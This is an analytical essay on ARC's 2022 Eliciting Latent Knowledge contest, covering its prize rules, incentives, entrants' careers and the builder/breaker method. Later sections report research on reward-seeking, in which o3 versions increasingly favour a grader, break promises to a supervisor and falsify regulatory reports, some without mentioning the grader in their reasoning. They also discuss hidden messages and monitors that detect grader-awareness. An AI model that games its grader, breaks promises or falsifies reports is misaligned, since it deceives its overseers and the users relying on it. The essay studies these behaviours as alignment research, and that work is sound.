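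Another participant, commenting on the first-round results in the ARC thread, said they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be blind alleys. They weren't sure whether this reflected on their fitness for the field, but they had learned some basics of machine learning along the way. ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and even an entry that won nothing could do that. It would have done so better if ARC had replied with a sentence naming the counterexample that applied. ARC had already sorted most entries by counterexample, so that sentence would usually have taken very little time to write.

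### The same contest in 2026

In 2022, an entrant usually had to spend hours on a proposal, but by 2026 AI could produce a fluent technical one in minutes. The 2027 edition of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shows how this affects the people who have to judge such work.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems. Authors may then be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its committee forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Other conferences were growing too, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

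The public list that STOC posted after its November 2026 deadline has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number and slightly above the forecast. The number rose despite new rules meant to keep it down, including a limit of five papers per author. There might have been many more without the limit, but nobody can tell from one year's figures.

The ELK contest could have handled twice as many entries if the extra ones had contained the same ideas. In the example above, another 197 entries would add 99 hours of sorting to the original 395. But entries to a contest that pays cash could increase much more than submissions to a conference. Suppose an entry takes 20 hours and the entrant values their time at $50 an hour. The entry then costs $1,000, so with a $5,000 prize it is worth sending only if the chance of winning is at least 20 per cent. If AI lowers the cost to $20, a chance of 0.4 per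 cent is enough.

ARC's rule on multiple entries discouraged people from splitting one good idea into several, but it would not discourage someone from sending a hundred poor ones. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that at least one qualified would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A limit of five entries per person would reduce that to about 5 per cent. If a hundred people each sent a hundred entries, ARC would also need 5,000 hours to sort them at half an hour each, compared with 250 hours if each person sent five.

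A limit works only if the organiser knows who is entering. STOC requires all listed authors to be human and publishes their names. ARC would not have to publish names, since it could check the identity of an entrant like "P" privately. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limits each author to 25 papers. From 2027, it also allows each author only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer by having published at certain conferences. A limit of one entry per newcomer would be tolerable for a contest that hoped to discover new people, and it would stop unknown entrants from submitting hundreds of proposals.

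Limiting the number of entries does not make each one easier to judge. In 2022, an entrant who did not understand the problem would often write something confused. An AI can write a clear proposal with a plausible paragraph on each of the nine published features of the hard case. If one paragraph contains a subtle mistake, the judge has to find it, so sorting starts to take nearly as long as breaking a new idea. At three hours per entry instead of half an hour, sorting 197 entries would take 591 hours, more than all the work in the original example.

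STOC papers contain theorems, whose proofs can be written in a form that a computer can check, however many papers arrive. ELK had no precise statement to prove, so ARC could not have filtered its entries this way.

However, ARC could use AI for the sorting. STOC allows its reviewers to use language models, and it makes submissions public partly so that they can do this without breaking confidentiality. ARC kept entries private during the contest, so it would have to ask entrants for permission or run the model itself. An AI that matched entries to known counterexamples would save the most time on ideas that ARC had seen many times before. Its worst mistake would be to match a new idea to an old counterexample, because ARC was looking for new ideas and would miss one. A person would need to check a sample of the rejected entries, especially unusual ones.

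STOC asks authors for a 20-to-30-minute video to find out whether they understand their work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear in the video and give the talk personally, although AI may help with the slides. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

ARC would have had an even better reason to ask for a video, because it was partly looking for people to hire. Watching a 25-minute video from everyone who won a prize or an honourable mention would have taken about 23 hours. But an entrant can rehearse a talk that an AI has written. A short call would be harder to prepare for, because ARC could describe a new counterexample and ask the entrant how to change the proposal to handle it.

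The total cost of the prizes could also become a problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any proposal that it thought cleared the bar, with no limit on the number of winners. At the average paid per entry in 2022, including honourable mentions, 2,000 entries would cost about $2.8 million. ARC could reduce the cost by publishing counterexamples as soon as it found them. But an entrant with an AI could revise a proposal within the hour, so ARC would also need to judge every proposal in a round against the same fixed list.

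## What behaviour does the rule reward?

The Alignment Research Center wanted the contest to teach people about the problem and, according to Holden Karnofsky, to find possible hires. Both aims concern people more than proposals, so the rule served these aims if people who understood the problem tended to win.

Karnofsky is a good test case, with almost no formal technical education and no experience writing machine learning code. After 10 to 15 hours of reading, thinking on walks and sending ARC a batch of rough ideas, Karnofsky did not seem to be on track for a prize. Another 10 to 15 hours produced the proposals that would have earned $15,000. Karnofsky wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but had reached the goal of understanding the ELK report well enough to "nitpick" it, which is what the rule rewarded. An outsider would probably have needed longer, because Karnofsky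 had talked with Christiano at length and questioned a draft of the report.

Ajeya Cotra, who spent about 100 hours helping to write the report, guessed that an entrant like her would have needed 10 hours to read the finished text and find an initial idea, and 10 more to develop that idea into an algorithm and a counterexample. With a 50 per cent chance of the $5,000 minimum prize, that comes to $125 an hour. Most people could expect less, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded an average of $1,269 per proposal, or about $63 an hour for 20 hours' work. ARC was offering interns $15,000 a month at the time, which is about $87 an hour for a 40-hour week. So the contest paid well only for people who already understood ARC's research.

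### What a sensible entrant would do

Entrants first had to learn the list of counterexamples. Karnofsky expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. This learning was close to the purpose of the contest. It also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) some unpaid proofreading. In the ARC thread, one reader asked whether a sentence in the report should have referred to the direct translator instead of the human simulator, and another questioned a footnote about strange correlations.

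Entrants then had to find a gap in the list and describe an idea that used it. ARC accepted a broad idea if it came with one specific version that ARC's researchers could understand precisely. Without a fixed version, an entrant could have answered every objection by changing what the proposal meant.

The rule rewarded entrants for finding flaws in their own ideas before ARC did. An entrant had to repair any flaw already on the list, but could raise the prize by describing a new one. This gave entrants a reason to point out new weaknesses in their plans, which people who apply for money usually have a reason to hide.

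Entrants had no such reason to point out an old flaw they could not repair. An entrant who noticed one might do best to say nothing and hope ARC missed it. If it was unclear whether a flaw was new, the entrant would want to describe it so that it looked new.

The rule also gave most people little reason to keep improving a proposal once it had got past the list, because few could expect to win the $50,000 prize. Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), a forecasting question with 25 participants, put the chance of an award at 31 per cent. If ARC had paid at most one such prize, its expected value on that forecast was $15,500, or about $79 for each of the 197 entries. Someone with an unusually strong idea had a better chance of winning, but for an average entrant, weeks of extra work on such a proposal would not have been worth it.

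### When an extra part earns the money

An entrant could also get past the list by making a proposal more complicated. Suppose training picks the reporter with the lowest penalty, and the builder can penalise complexity, computation time or both:

| | Complexity | Time | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bad reporter A | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Bad reporter B | 20 | 4 | 24 |

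Either penalty alone selects a bad reporter, but the sum selects the translator. The combination still would not have won a prize, because the breaker could use the published features to describe a larger predictor. The translator's penalties might then be 30 each, or 60 in total, while the bad reporters' totals stay at 24. So the list gave good protection against entrants who only combined old penalties.

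The nine features gave less protection against an extra part that none of them addressed. The clearest case is the group of entries that penalised the reporter for using too many variables. Because of extra ingredients in these entries, the Alignment Research Center usually didn't have to decide whether the basic idea deserved a prize. An entrant who submitted only that idea risked getting nothing, but could win by adding another mechanism, even though the central weakness remained. With the extra mechanism, the strategy fails in ways that aren't on the published list, but it doesn't necessarily fail in fewer ways.

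ARC did learn from some additions. For example, stopping the reporter from hiding messages in its phrasing led to the counterexample about free details, which is relevant to any scheme that rewards informative answers. But a counterexample that exploits a quirk of one added mechanism matters only to people who use that mechanism. ARC could have paid the minimum prize only when the new counterexample would interest somebody who had never seen the entry. This would have required more judgement, but it would have made complication for its own sake less profitable.

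The rule gave proposals no credit for being likely to work in practice, so a simple, fairly reliable method could lose to an elaborate one with an unfamiliar flaw.

### Paying for the same idea many times

ARC paid many people for ideas it already knew. Not counting Karnofsky, fifteen winners proposed making the reporter useful to a second AI, and their prizes alone totaled at least $75,000.

This was poor value as a way to buy research. It makes more sense as a way to find researchers, because each person who reaches a known idea alone provides separate evidence of ability. That evidence is weaker if they had help, and the rule did little to reveal who had helped whom.

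David Dalrymple voluntarily asked that a quarter of a $5,000 retroactive prize, or $1,250, go to Scott Viteri for an earlier comment. ARC had no rule that would have given Viteri this money. Viteri later won $10,000 for a separate proposal, but someone who only wrote useful comments would have depended on the winners' generosity.

Helping a rival did not directly hurt an entrant's chances, since ARC set no limit on the number of prizes, but discussing an idea in public could add to the list of counterexamples. Sharing ideas within a team was safer. In the first round, ARC paid Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel $5,000 for a joint proposal and paid Hilton another $10,000 individually.

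### Where the winners went

ARC wanted to hire one or two researchers in early 2022. It now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and Hilton is the only prize winner among them. Hilton, Christiano and Mark Xu wrote *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a recruitment notice from June 2023. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, describes Hilton as ARC's executive director in its profile *Jacob Hilton*. Christiano took that post when he returned in 2026.

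ARC probably did not need a contest to find Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before founding ARC, so the two may well have known each other already. The prize could still have shown that Hilton was good at this kind of work, or persuaded Hilton to do more of it.

Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, came from a more distant field. Marks was finishing a doctorate at Harvard on p-adic Hodge theory, an area of pure mathematics connected with number theory, and received it in May 2023. By then Marks had completed the summer 2022 programme at MATS, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, and later became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic. Its scope, according to MATS's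 *Samuel Marks*, includes detecting when a language model is lying, even if this is hard to tell from the model's inputs and outputs. This problem is very close to the one ARC set in 2022.

Several other winners received grants within a few months. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report on what the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety among other things, paid for from January 2022 to April 2023:

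| Winner | Decision | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Shiller | July 2022 | $11,000 | Research on digital consciousness |
| Simon Skade | August 2022 | $35,625 | Three months' independent study of alignment |
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022 | $20,000 | Six months' research on preventing steganography |

Cunningham's grant has the most obvious link to the contest. Cunningham's winning proposal belonged to the family that ARC answered with a counterexample based on steganography, or hidden messages. Seven months after ARC published that counterexample, Cunningham had money to work on the problem behind it. The grant summary doesn't mention the contest, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed. Winning did not commit anybody to work on ELK, and Shiller's grant was for a different subject.

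The fund also paid for an event where winners could discuss their research with each other and with professional alignment researchers. Bergal and colleagues give its cost as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, thought the case for it was straightforward because the contest had "(presumably)" selected people unusually likely to contribute to alignment. A prize can help a winner's career even if it measures ability badly, because funders may treat winning as evidence of ability.

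### What did the prize cause?

Some winners would have worked on alignment without the prize. The ELK report thanks Karnofsky and Carl Shulman for commenting on it before publication, and Abram Demski was already an alignment researcher. The contest didn't discover such people or bring them into the field, though it may have changed what they thought about for a few weeks.

There is better evidence that the money increased effort. One of the four retroactive prize winners had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month and had not expected to win. This person told the Alignment Research Center that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

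Another participant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before the contest, later described ELK as one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People discussed their proposals over meals and held weekend retreats about them. The participant invited a friend to come and work on ELK, and the friend stayed in Berkeley to learn technical AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic. The participant's best guess was that this had greatly sped up the friend's career, an effect that a list of winners would not show. It is hard to say how much of the effect came from the prizes, because the ELK report had appeared only weeks earlier and gave people a concrete problem whether or not they wanted the money. The participant also had some sympathy for the view that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking about others.

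ARC's uncertainty about borderline proposals makes it possible to measure part of the contest's effect. If its decisions near the bar were partly arbitrary, people who narrowly won $5,000 should have been similar to those who narrowly missed and received $1,000. A difference in their later careers would then be evidence of what winning did. But there were only 24 honourable mentions and probably somewhat more than 16 minimum prizes. If 12 of 24 people with honourable mentions and 12 of 16 minimum-prize winners went on to work in alignment, the difference could easily be chance. The comparison would also miss anything the contest did for both groups, such as teaching them the problem. And ARC named the prize winners but not the people who received honourable mentions, so an outsider could not easily make the comparison.

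The Alignment Research Center was "quite happy" with how many people engaged with ELK, and surprised by the number and quality of the entries. Neither Christiano nor Xu seems to have published a later judgement on whether the contest was worth its cost. The Center was offering researchers salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year, so the $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions would have paid one researcher for between eight and 22 months. If the contest brought one capable person into the field for a few years who would otherwise have stayed out, it was probably worth the money. Marks is the most plausible candidate among the winners, but a mathematician who chose to spend part of January 2022 on an alignment problem may have entered the field anyway.

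## Does a worst-case test reject ideas that would work?

The Alignment Research Center's rule was bound to reject some ideas that would work, because it ignored how likely a counterexample was. The center conceded in its announcement that the failures it described "may or may not come up in practice".

Suppose that exactly one of the five situations w1 to w5 is the real world, with a 39 per cent chance that it is w1, a 1 per cent chance that it is w2 and a 20 per cent chance for each of the others. Entry A fails only in w2, so it has a 99 per cent chance of working, but it wins nothing because ARC has already published w2. Entry B fails in w4 and w5, so it has a 60 per cent chance of working, yet it wins at least $5,000. Anyone with a real diamond to protect would choose entry A.

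People who defended the rejections sometimes granted that a rejected idea might work in practice. In the Alignment Research Center thread, the person who gave a counterexample to the series of evaluators from H1 to H100 added that such training might produce an honest reporter in practice, though they were sceptical. Another commenter said they would naturally start with something similar in the real world, and felt "a bit frustrated" at not finding a version that worked in the game.

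Some ideas failed mainly because they needed too much computation. One was to have AI help people do science until they understood what the predictor knew. One commenter in the thread granted that such options "do feel like they work if you have enough compute", while another guessed that they would fail anyway, for stranger reasons. An owner with enough computing power might still want to try one.

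A third concession was about a proposal to make the parts of a neural network communicate in ordinary language. Weaker AIs would paraphrase each message before passing it on, to stop the parts from hiding codes in their wording. According to the reply, this would be safe if developers trained each part to follow a process that people understand. It would limit what the system could do, but it "may still be good enough to carry the day". If developers instead trained the messages to produce good results, people could read every word without understanding why the system worked.

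The breaker could even defeat a strategy by imagining people who think differently from real ones. A reader of the ELK report asked why it assumed that humans reason with Bayes nets. One reply was that such people are possible, and that a good strategy should not fail in a world where they live. In practice this probably did little to hinder builders, since they could use abilities that real people have but the Bayes net leaves out.

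### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued against the method in general in a comment on Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. In Turner's view, the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Each counterexample removes some simple ideas, so the next proposal needs extra parts to handle it, and the researchers can lose track of the original problem.

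Turner's example is also about a diamond. Developers start with a model that has learned by predicting data and imitating people. They then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. Turner conjectured that when these rewards began, the model would know about training in general but would not be modelling its own training in detail. The first rewards would therefore strengthen whatever circuits recognise diamonds. Once those circuits were producing the rewarded behaviour, training would have little left to correct, so a circuit that models the training process might never develop.

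A breaker would reply that the model might learn to predict the feedback and pursue high scores. Turner accepted that this could happen and that researchers should keep it in mind. But Turner disliked it when researchers went on to conclude that basic reinforcement learning will not work and started designing something much more complicated. Turner would rather ask which training conditions would cause the problem. Researchers could take a model trained by imitation, find the concepts behind its early decisions, and see which of them reinforcement learning strengthens.

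The same objection limits how far the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies in practice. The theorem concerns training that does not favour any one of several equally capable systems over the others. Turner argues that real training does favour some systems, because it starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps. If it usually favours an honest reporter, a method with no guarantee could still be reliable.

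### Demski's reply

Demski answered that the builder is allowed to make these arguments. In Demski's account, the game is a search through possible plans, and a counterexample is a reason to think less of a plan. The builder can return to that plan if the others turn out worse. Demski thought that someone who treats every counterexample as decisive is playing badly, and didn't blame the game for that. Turner largely agreed, and explained that the criticism was of the method as Turner remembered people practising it, rather than of the ideal version.

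Demski illustrated the probabilistic version with coins. The builder's plan works if at least one coin comes up heads, and the breaker points out that they might all come up tails. With ten coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure means an irreversible catastrophe. With a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adds that an unlikely counterexample can be a sign of many others like it. Suppose a breaker could describe 30 independent ways the plan could fail, each with a 3 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent, so a builder who dismissed each one separately would have a plan that probably fails.

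Demski thought that if the breaker finds a testable assumption, the builder could also respond by testing it. But Demski was wary of applying the results to much more capable systems, and compared this to guessing the landscape beyond a hill from measurements on the near side. Turner replied that settling such questions by experiment had been most of the point.

They still disagreed about what large networks contain. Demski thought that before any training, a big enough network might already contain both small subnetworks that model the training process and small subnetworks that do what the developers want. Training would then have to favor one kind over the other. Turner objected that by this argument every possible loss function would fail, even a perfect one, and that Demski had singled out one kind of subnetwork from a huge range. Demski would have considered much of the problem solved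 if someone had found a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out the unwanted kind.

Demski's reply defends the method well but the contest less well. The contest did not accept arguments from probability, and entrants could not run experiments on systems that did not yet exist.

### Ranking ideas by probability

One participant later reviewed the ELK report and found its focus on the worst case strange. This reviewer wanted researchers to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of misaligned AI. ARC might estimate, for example, that a proposal made a direct translator 2 per cent more likely. The reviewer also wanted ELK discussed in cases of medium difficulty, and asked what would make ARC give up on the worst case. One possibility was that ARC came to expect human-level AI within two years and still had no solution.

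A ranking would have helped developers more in choosing which idea to try first, but it would have been hard to produce in 2022, when nobody could measure a difference of 2 per cent. Most of ARC's counterexamples also depend on the assumption that imitating people can be easier than translating. A judge who thought this 80 per cent likely to hold for future AI would give every proposal that fails in that case at most a 20 per cent chance of working. The ranking would then depend on guesses about other, much smaller differences between the proposals.

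ARC could have kept its rule for awarding prizes and also published, with each counterexample, a rough probability that real systems will be like the one described. Knowing that a proposal fails in a case ARC considers 70 per cent likely is far more useful to a developer than knowing only that it fails. Readers could then have disputed the probability without rejecting the counterexample.

Leaving out probabilities may lead people to give up. One example in a later forum discussion was Alice, an imaginary researcher who spends a few months on ELK, decides that she can make no progress and moves to AI governance. One commenter thought that the theoretical objections did not justify this, and compared ELK to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists know of no fast method that solves every case exactly, but many special cases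 are easy. If all the cities lie along one straight road, for instance, the salesman can drive to one end, then to the other, and then home. By this analogy, Alice would be wrong to conclude from the hard cases that the easy ones are hopeless too.

### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The entrant who asked whether an exponentially unlikely counterexample would count had a theorem in mind. The theorem would show that, under certain conditions, the probability of learning the wrong reporter shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters in the model. Developers could then train models "until the end of the universe" without expecting to see a single failure.

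The Alignment Research Center accepted random failures only if they were rare in every possible world. Let p(w) be the probability that the real world is w, and f(w) the probability that training fails in that world. The overall risk is the sum of p(w) × f(w) over all worlds. ARC instead limited the largest value of f(w).

Two strategies with the same overall risk could therefore get different verdicts, depending on whether the risk came from f(w) or p(w). A good reason to treat them differently is that a builder can calculate f(w) from the random choices in the training method, whereas p(w) is an opinion about the world. But the rule applied just as strictly when everyone agreed on p(w).

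The entrant wanted to use the theorem to rescue the idea of training against many evaluators. Suppose a committee of 50 experts, drawn at random from a pool of 100, judges each training example. There are about 10²⁹ possible committees, so a reporter could never simulate them all. The entrant hoped to prove that training was exponentially unlikely to produce a reporter that imitates the full group of 100.

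That hope looks doubtful if the committees vote. When most of the 100 experts would answer "yes", a random committee is more likely than not to do the same. A reporter that imitates the full group therefore always gives the best available guess, and it has to simulate only 100 people instead of an enormous number of committees.

An event that is rare in training can also become common in use. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on alignment methods that look inside models, gives this as the main reason to study events too rare to find by sampling. In the SmartVault, for example, if one action sequence in a billion fools the camera, a random test will almost certainly miss it. But a search through ten billion sequences will probably find about ten, and it will rank them above the others because their forecast footage looks perfect. So a builder who argues from probability has to use the probability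 of failure under the search, which may be far higher than in the training data.

### Can people read the truth from a model's internals?

Turner's question about which dangers are real is easier to study now than it was in 2022. Part of that question is whether translation is as hard in real models as in the breakers' worlds.

The simplest reporter is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a fixed weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. According to *Intention Collapse* (2026), a paper on measuring what language models know before they answer, Burns and colleagues showed in 2022 that probes could find directions corresponding to truth and falsehood without labelled answers, using a method called contrast-consistent search. But consistency alone cannot identify the truth, because a human simulator that answers "yes" to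 "the diamond is in the room" will also answer "no" to "the diamond is not in the room".

The "quirky" language models of 2023, which give false answers in one persona, allowed a more direct test. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) reports that a context such as the name "Bob" triggered the errors, and that the middle layers often represented the correct answer independently of the model's final output.

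Later work continued in this direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes can generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, and identified the main difficulty as questions whose answers people cannot check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, rather than training a separate probe.

These results are evidence that the breakers' worlds do not describe current language models well. For facts that people understand, a useful translator can be as small as a list of weights. A developer who wants to check today's models has little reason to reject every probe just because a much larger model might need a translator of unlimited size.

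But the human simulator may be just as small. A model that has learned to predict people probably represents what they would believe, and a probe could read that belief instead. Suppose one internal number represents whether the diamond is there and another represents whether a person would think so. Each is zero when its answer is "no". When the answer is "yes", the first has size a and the second has size b. In the training examples the two answers always agree.

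Many combinations of weights fit those examples perfectly. If training also penalises the sum of the squared weights, it picks the combination that gives b²/(a² + b²) in World B, where the diamond is gone but a person would think it was safe. A result near 0 means "no" and one near 1 means "yes":

| How strongly the model represents each | a | b | Probe's output in World B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
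| Truth more strongly | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | No, which is correct |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Undecided |
| Human belief more strongly | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | Yes, which is wrong |

The breaker only has to describe the last row for the probe to fail the worst-case test. A developer with a particular model wants to know which row that model is in. To find out, they need examples where people are wrong but somebody knows the truth, such as tampering that the developer arranged.

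In the quirky models, the truth differs from the model's output but still matches what a well-informed person would believe, because the researchers knew the right answers. A probe that read human belief could therefore have done equally well.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* brings experiments closer to ideas from the contest. The method trains a language model under several levels of oversight and tells it which level applies. After training, developers ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. ARC's counterexample to numbered evaluators also applies to this method, because training never includes the ideal evaluator. In 2022 the counterexample was only a story about a future system, but developers can now check how a trained model responds to this request by using questions that the ordinary evaluators get wrong but whose answers the developers know.

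### Does training produce models that follow the grader?

Breakers often assumed that a model would learn to predict its score and choose whatever scored highest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this happens in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used four versions saved during a reinforcement learning run, in which an automated grader scored the model's behaviour and training strengthened behaviour that earned high scores. The run was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

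A model that tries to do what users want and one that tries to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is:

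R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both the grader and the users, because if they had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have adopted style f because it assumed users would like it too.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The result was less clear for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started with a preference for the grader. Any bias in the method matters less when comparing versions of o3, because the same bias would affect them all.

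Averaged over 14 coding tests, the o3 versions sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some individual tests and uncertain on others. When the documents left out the grader and set two of the others against each other, the results changed much less.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise. The researchers used documents about honesty instead of coding style, and recorded how often the model broke its promise:

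| What the documents led the model to believe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Switching the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version also responded much more strongly in a test where it could falsify regulatory reports. The researchers considered whether later versions had learned the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them, and found that neither adequately explained the change.

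This evidence only partly supports Turner's conjecture. The early version depended less on its beliefs about the grader, as expected if a model starts with simpler concepts. But the dependence later grew, so what the model learned first did not prevent it. Turner made the prediction only for training whose first rewards strengthen the right concept, and nobody arranged o3's training to ensure that.

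On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it. Readable reasoning is therefore a useful but incomplete check, which is close to the warning in the reply to the proposal about ordinary language.

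Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings support both the breaker's claim that models can track how people score them and the builder's hope that people can detect this.

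### How close is this to a human simulator?

Like a human simulator, a model that follows the grader matches the process that produces the score, so it looks perfect in training as long as that process gives the right answer. More examples help only if the people or programs scoring them can recognise the cases where the process gets the answer wrong.

A human simulator differs from a reward-seeking model, though. Højmark and colleagues measured coding style, broken promises and false reports, and did not ask the models about facts that people could not check. They also count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. A human simulator needs no such beliefs to work out what a person would think about the diamond, so documents about a grader's preferences might not affect it.

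The experiment also relied on the models having roughly the same concepts of "grader", "user" and "developer" as the people who wrote the documents. The researchers had good reason to expect this, since a model deals with all three in training. In ARC's hard case, the model's concepts do not match people's. The experiment did not compare the computation needed to imitate a person with the computation needed to translate the predictor's knowledge, and most of ARC's counterexamples rely on that comparison.

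The evidence therefore supports some of ARC's rejections more than others. Rejecting a plan because the reporter might predict its evaluators is easier to justify in 2026 than it was in 2022, because training has since produced models that do something similar. Entrants still have a fair complaint if their plans failed only because translation might take unlimited code or computation. Probes on current models suggest that some translations are short, and no experiment has yet shown how quickly they grow.

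## What does it show when nobody can find a counterexample?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a counterexample to every kind of idea that won a prize, although it was unsure whether the one against compression was computationally feasible. It therefore never had to decide how far to trust a strategy that nobody could break. It would face that decision if a strategy survived, since Christiano did not expect a literal proof. The danger then would be accepting a strategy that would fail. Wrongly rejecting a strategy deprives the owner of the diamond of a useful method, but wrongly accepting one leaves the owner relying on a reporter that answers "yes" when the diamond is gone.

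### Corroboration without probability

Karl Popper argued that nobody can verify a scientific theory, but that a theory can earn what he called corroboration by standing up to tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with the claim that all swans are white. For Popper, seeing 1,000 white swans does not make the claim more credible, but one black swan can refute it. The claim that an ELK strategy works in every situation has the same form.

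Popper cared more about how severe tests were than how many there were. Sightings of black crows far outnumber measurements of the electron's charge, yet he considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than "all crows are black". By the same reasoning, one attack of an unfamiliar kind reveals more about an ELK strategy than a hundred further attempts with the nine published features.

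According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a theory that rules out more is less probable but easier to test. The worst-case standard does well on this account because "this strategy works in every possible world" rules out much more than "this strategy usually works", which gives the breaker many more chances to refute it.

Popper also thought that a statement of corroboration needs a date, because it describes only the tests so far. A record of failed attacks on an ELK strategy would therefore have to include the date of the last attack.

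Popper discussed a case that closely resembles the ELK game. Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can predict both the position and the momentum of a particle. Some physicists defended their reading of it by arguing that nobody could devise even an imaginary experiment that exceeded that precision. Popper objected that somebody still might, and proposed an experiment himself. Einstein found a mistake in it, and Popper later accepted that it failed. His logical point still holds, because the next imaginary experiment might have worked.

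For Popper, corroboration is no evidence that a theory is true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore asked why anyone should use a corroborated theory to make predictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that corroboration concerns only past performance, and infinitely many untested theories fit the same past observations. The same objection applies to the SmartVault, whose owner wants to know whether the reporter will be honest in the future. A list of failed attacks is useful to the owner only if it bears on that. Popper's Bayesian critics think it can, but they must first assign some probabilities.

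### How much should survival raise the odds?

Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a proposal is sound, and let d be the probability that the breaker finds a flaw if there is one. Assume that the breaker never rejects a sound proposal. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a surviving proposal is sound:

P(sound | survives) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose that p is 1 per cent. If the breaker finds 90 per cent of flaws, survival raises the probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 per cent. If the breaker finds 99 per cent, it rises to about 50 per cent. The reason is easier to see with a contest of about the size of ARC's, in which two entries are sound and 200 are not:

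| | Breaker finds 90% of flaws | Breaker finds 99% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound entries that survive | 20 | 2 |
| Sound entries that survive | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a survivor is sound | 9% | 50% |

If only one idea in a hundred is good, a breaker who catches nine in ten of the bad ones still leaves about ten bad survivors for every good one. When good ideas are rare, most of the test's value comes from catching the last few per cent of bad ideas.

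These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for ELK. Cryptographers can measure something similar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes in the easier tier of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Suppose all of those schemes are breakable, and one of the models attacks a new scheme of similar difficulty that beforehand has a 1 per cent chance of being sound. If the attack fails, that chance rises to only about 3 per cent for the weakest model and 7 per cent for the strongest.

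ARC could have roughly estimated d by giving a new breaker the proposals that ARC already knew how to break, without the counterexamples. The share that the newcomer broke would be the estimate. It would probably be too high, because the test would cover only flaws that somebody had already found.

### When breakers share a blind spot

More breakers should help. If two people each find 90 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. A third such person brings that down to 0.1 per cent.

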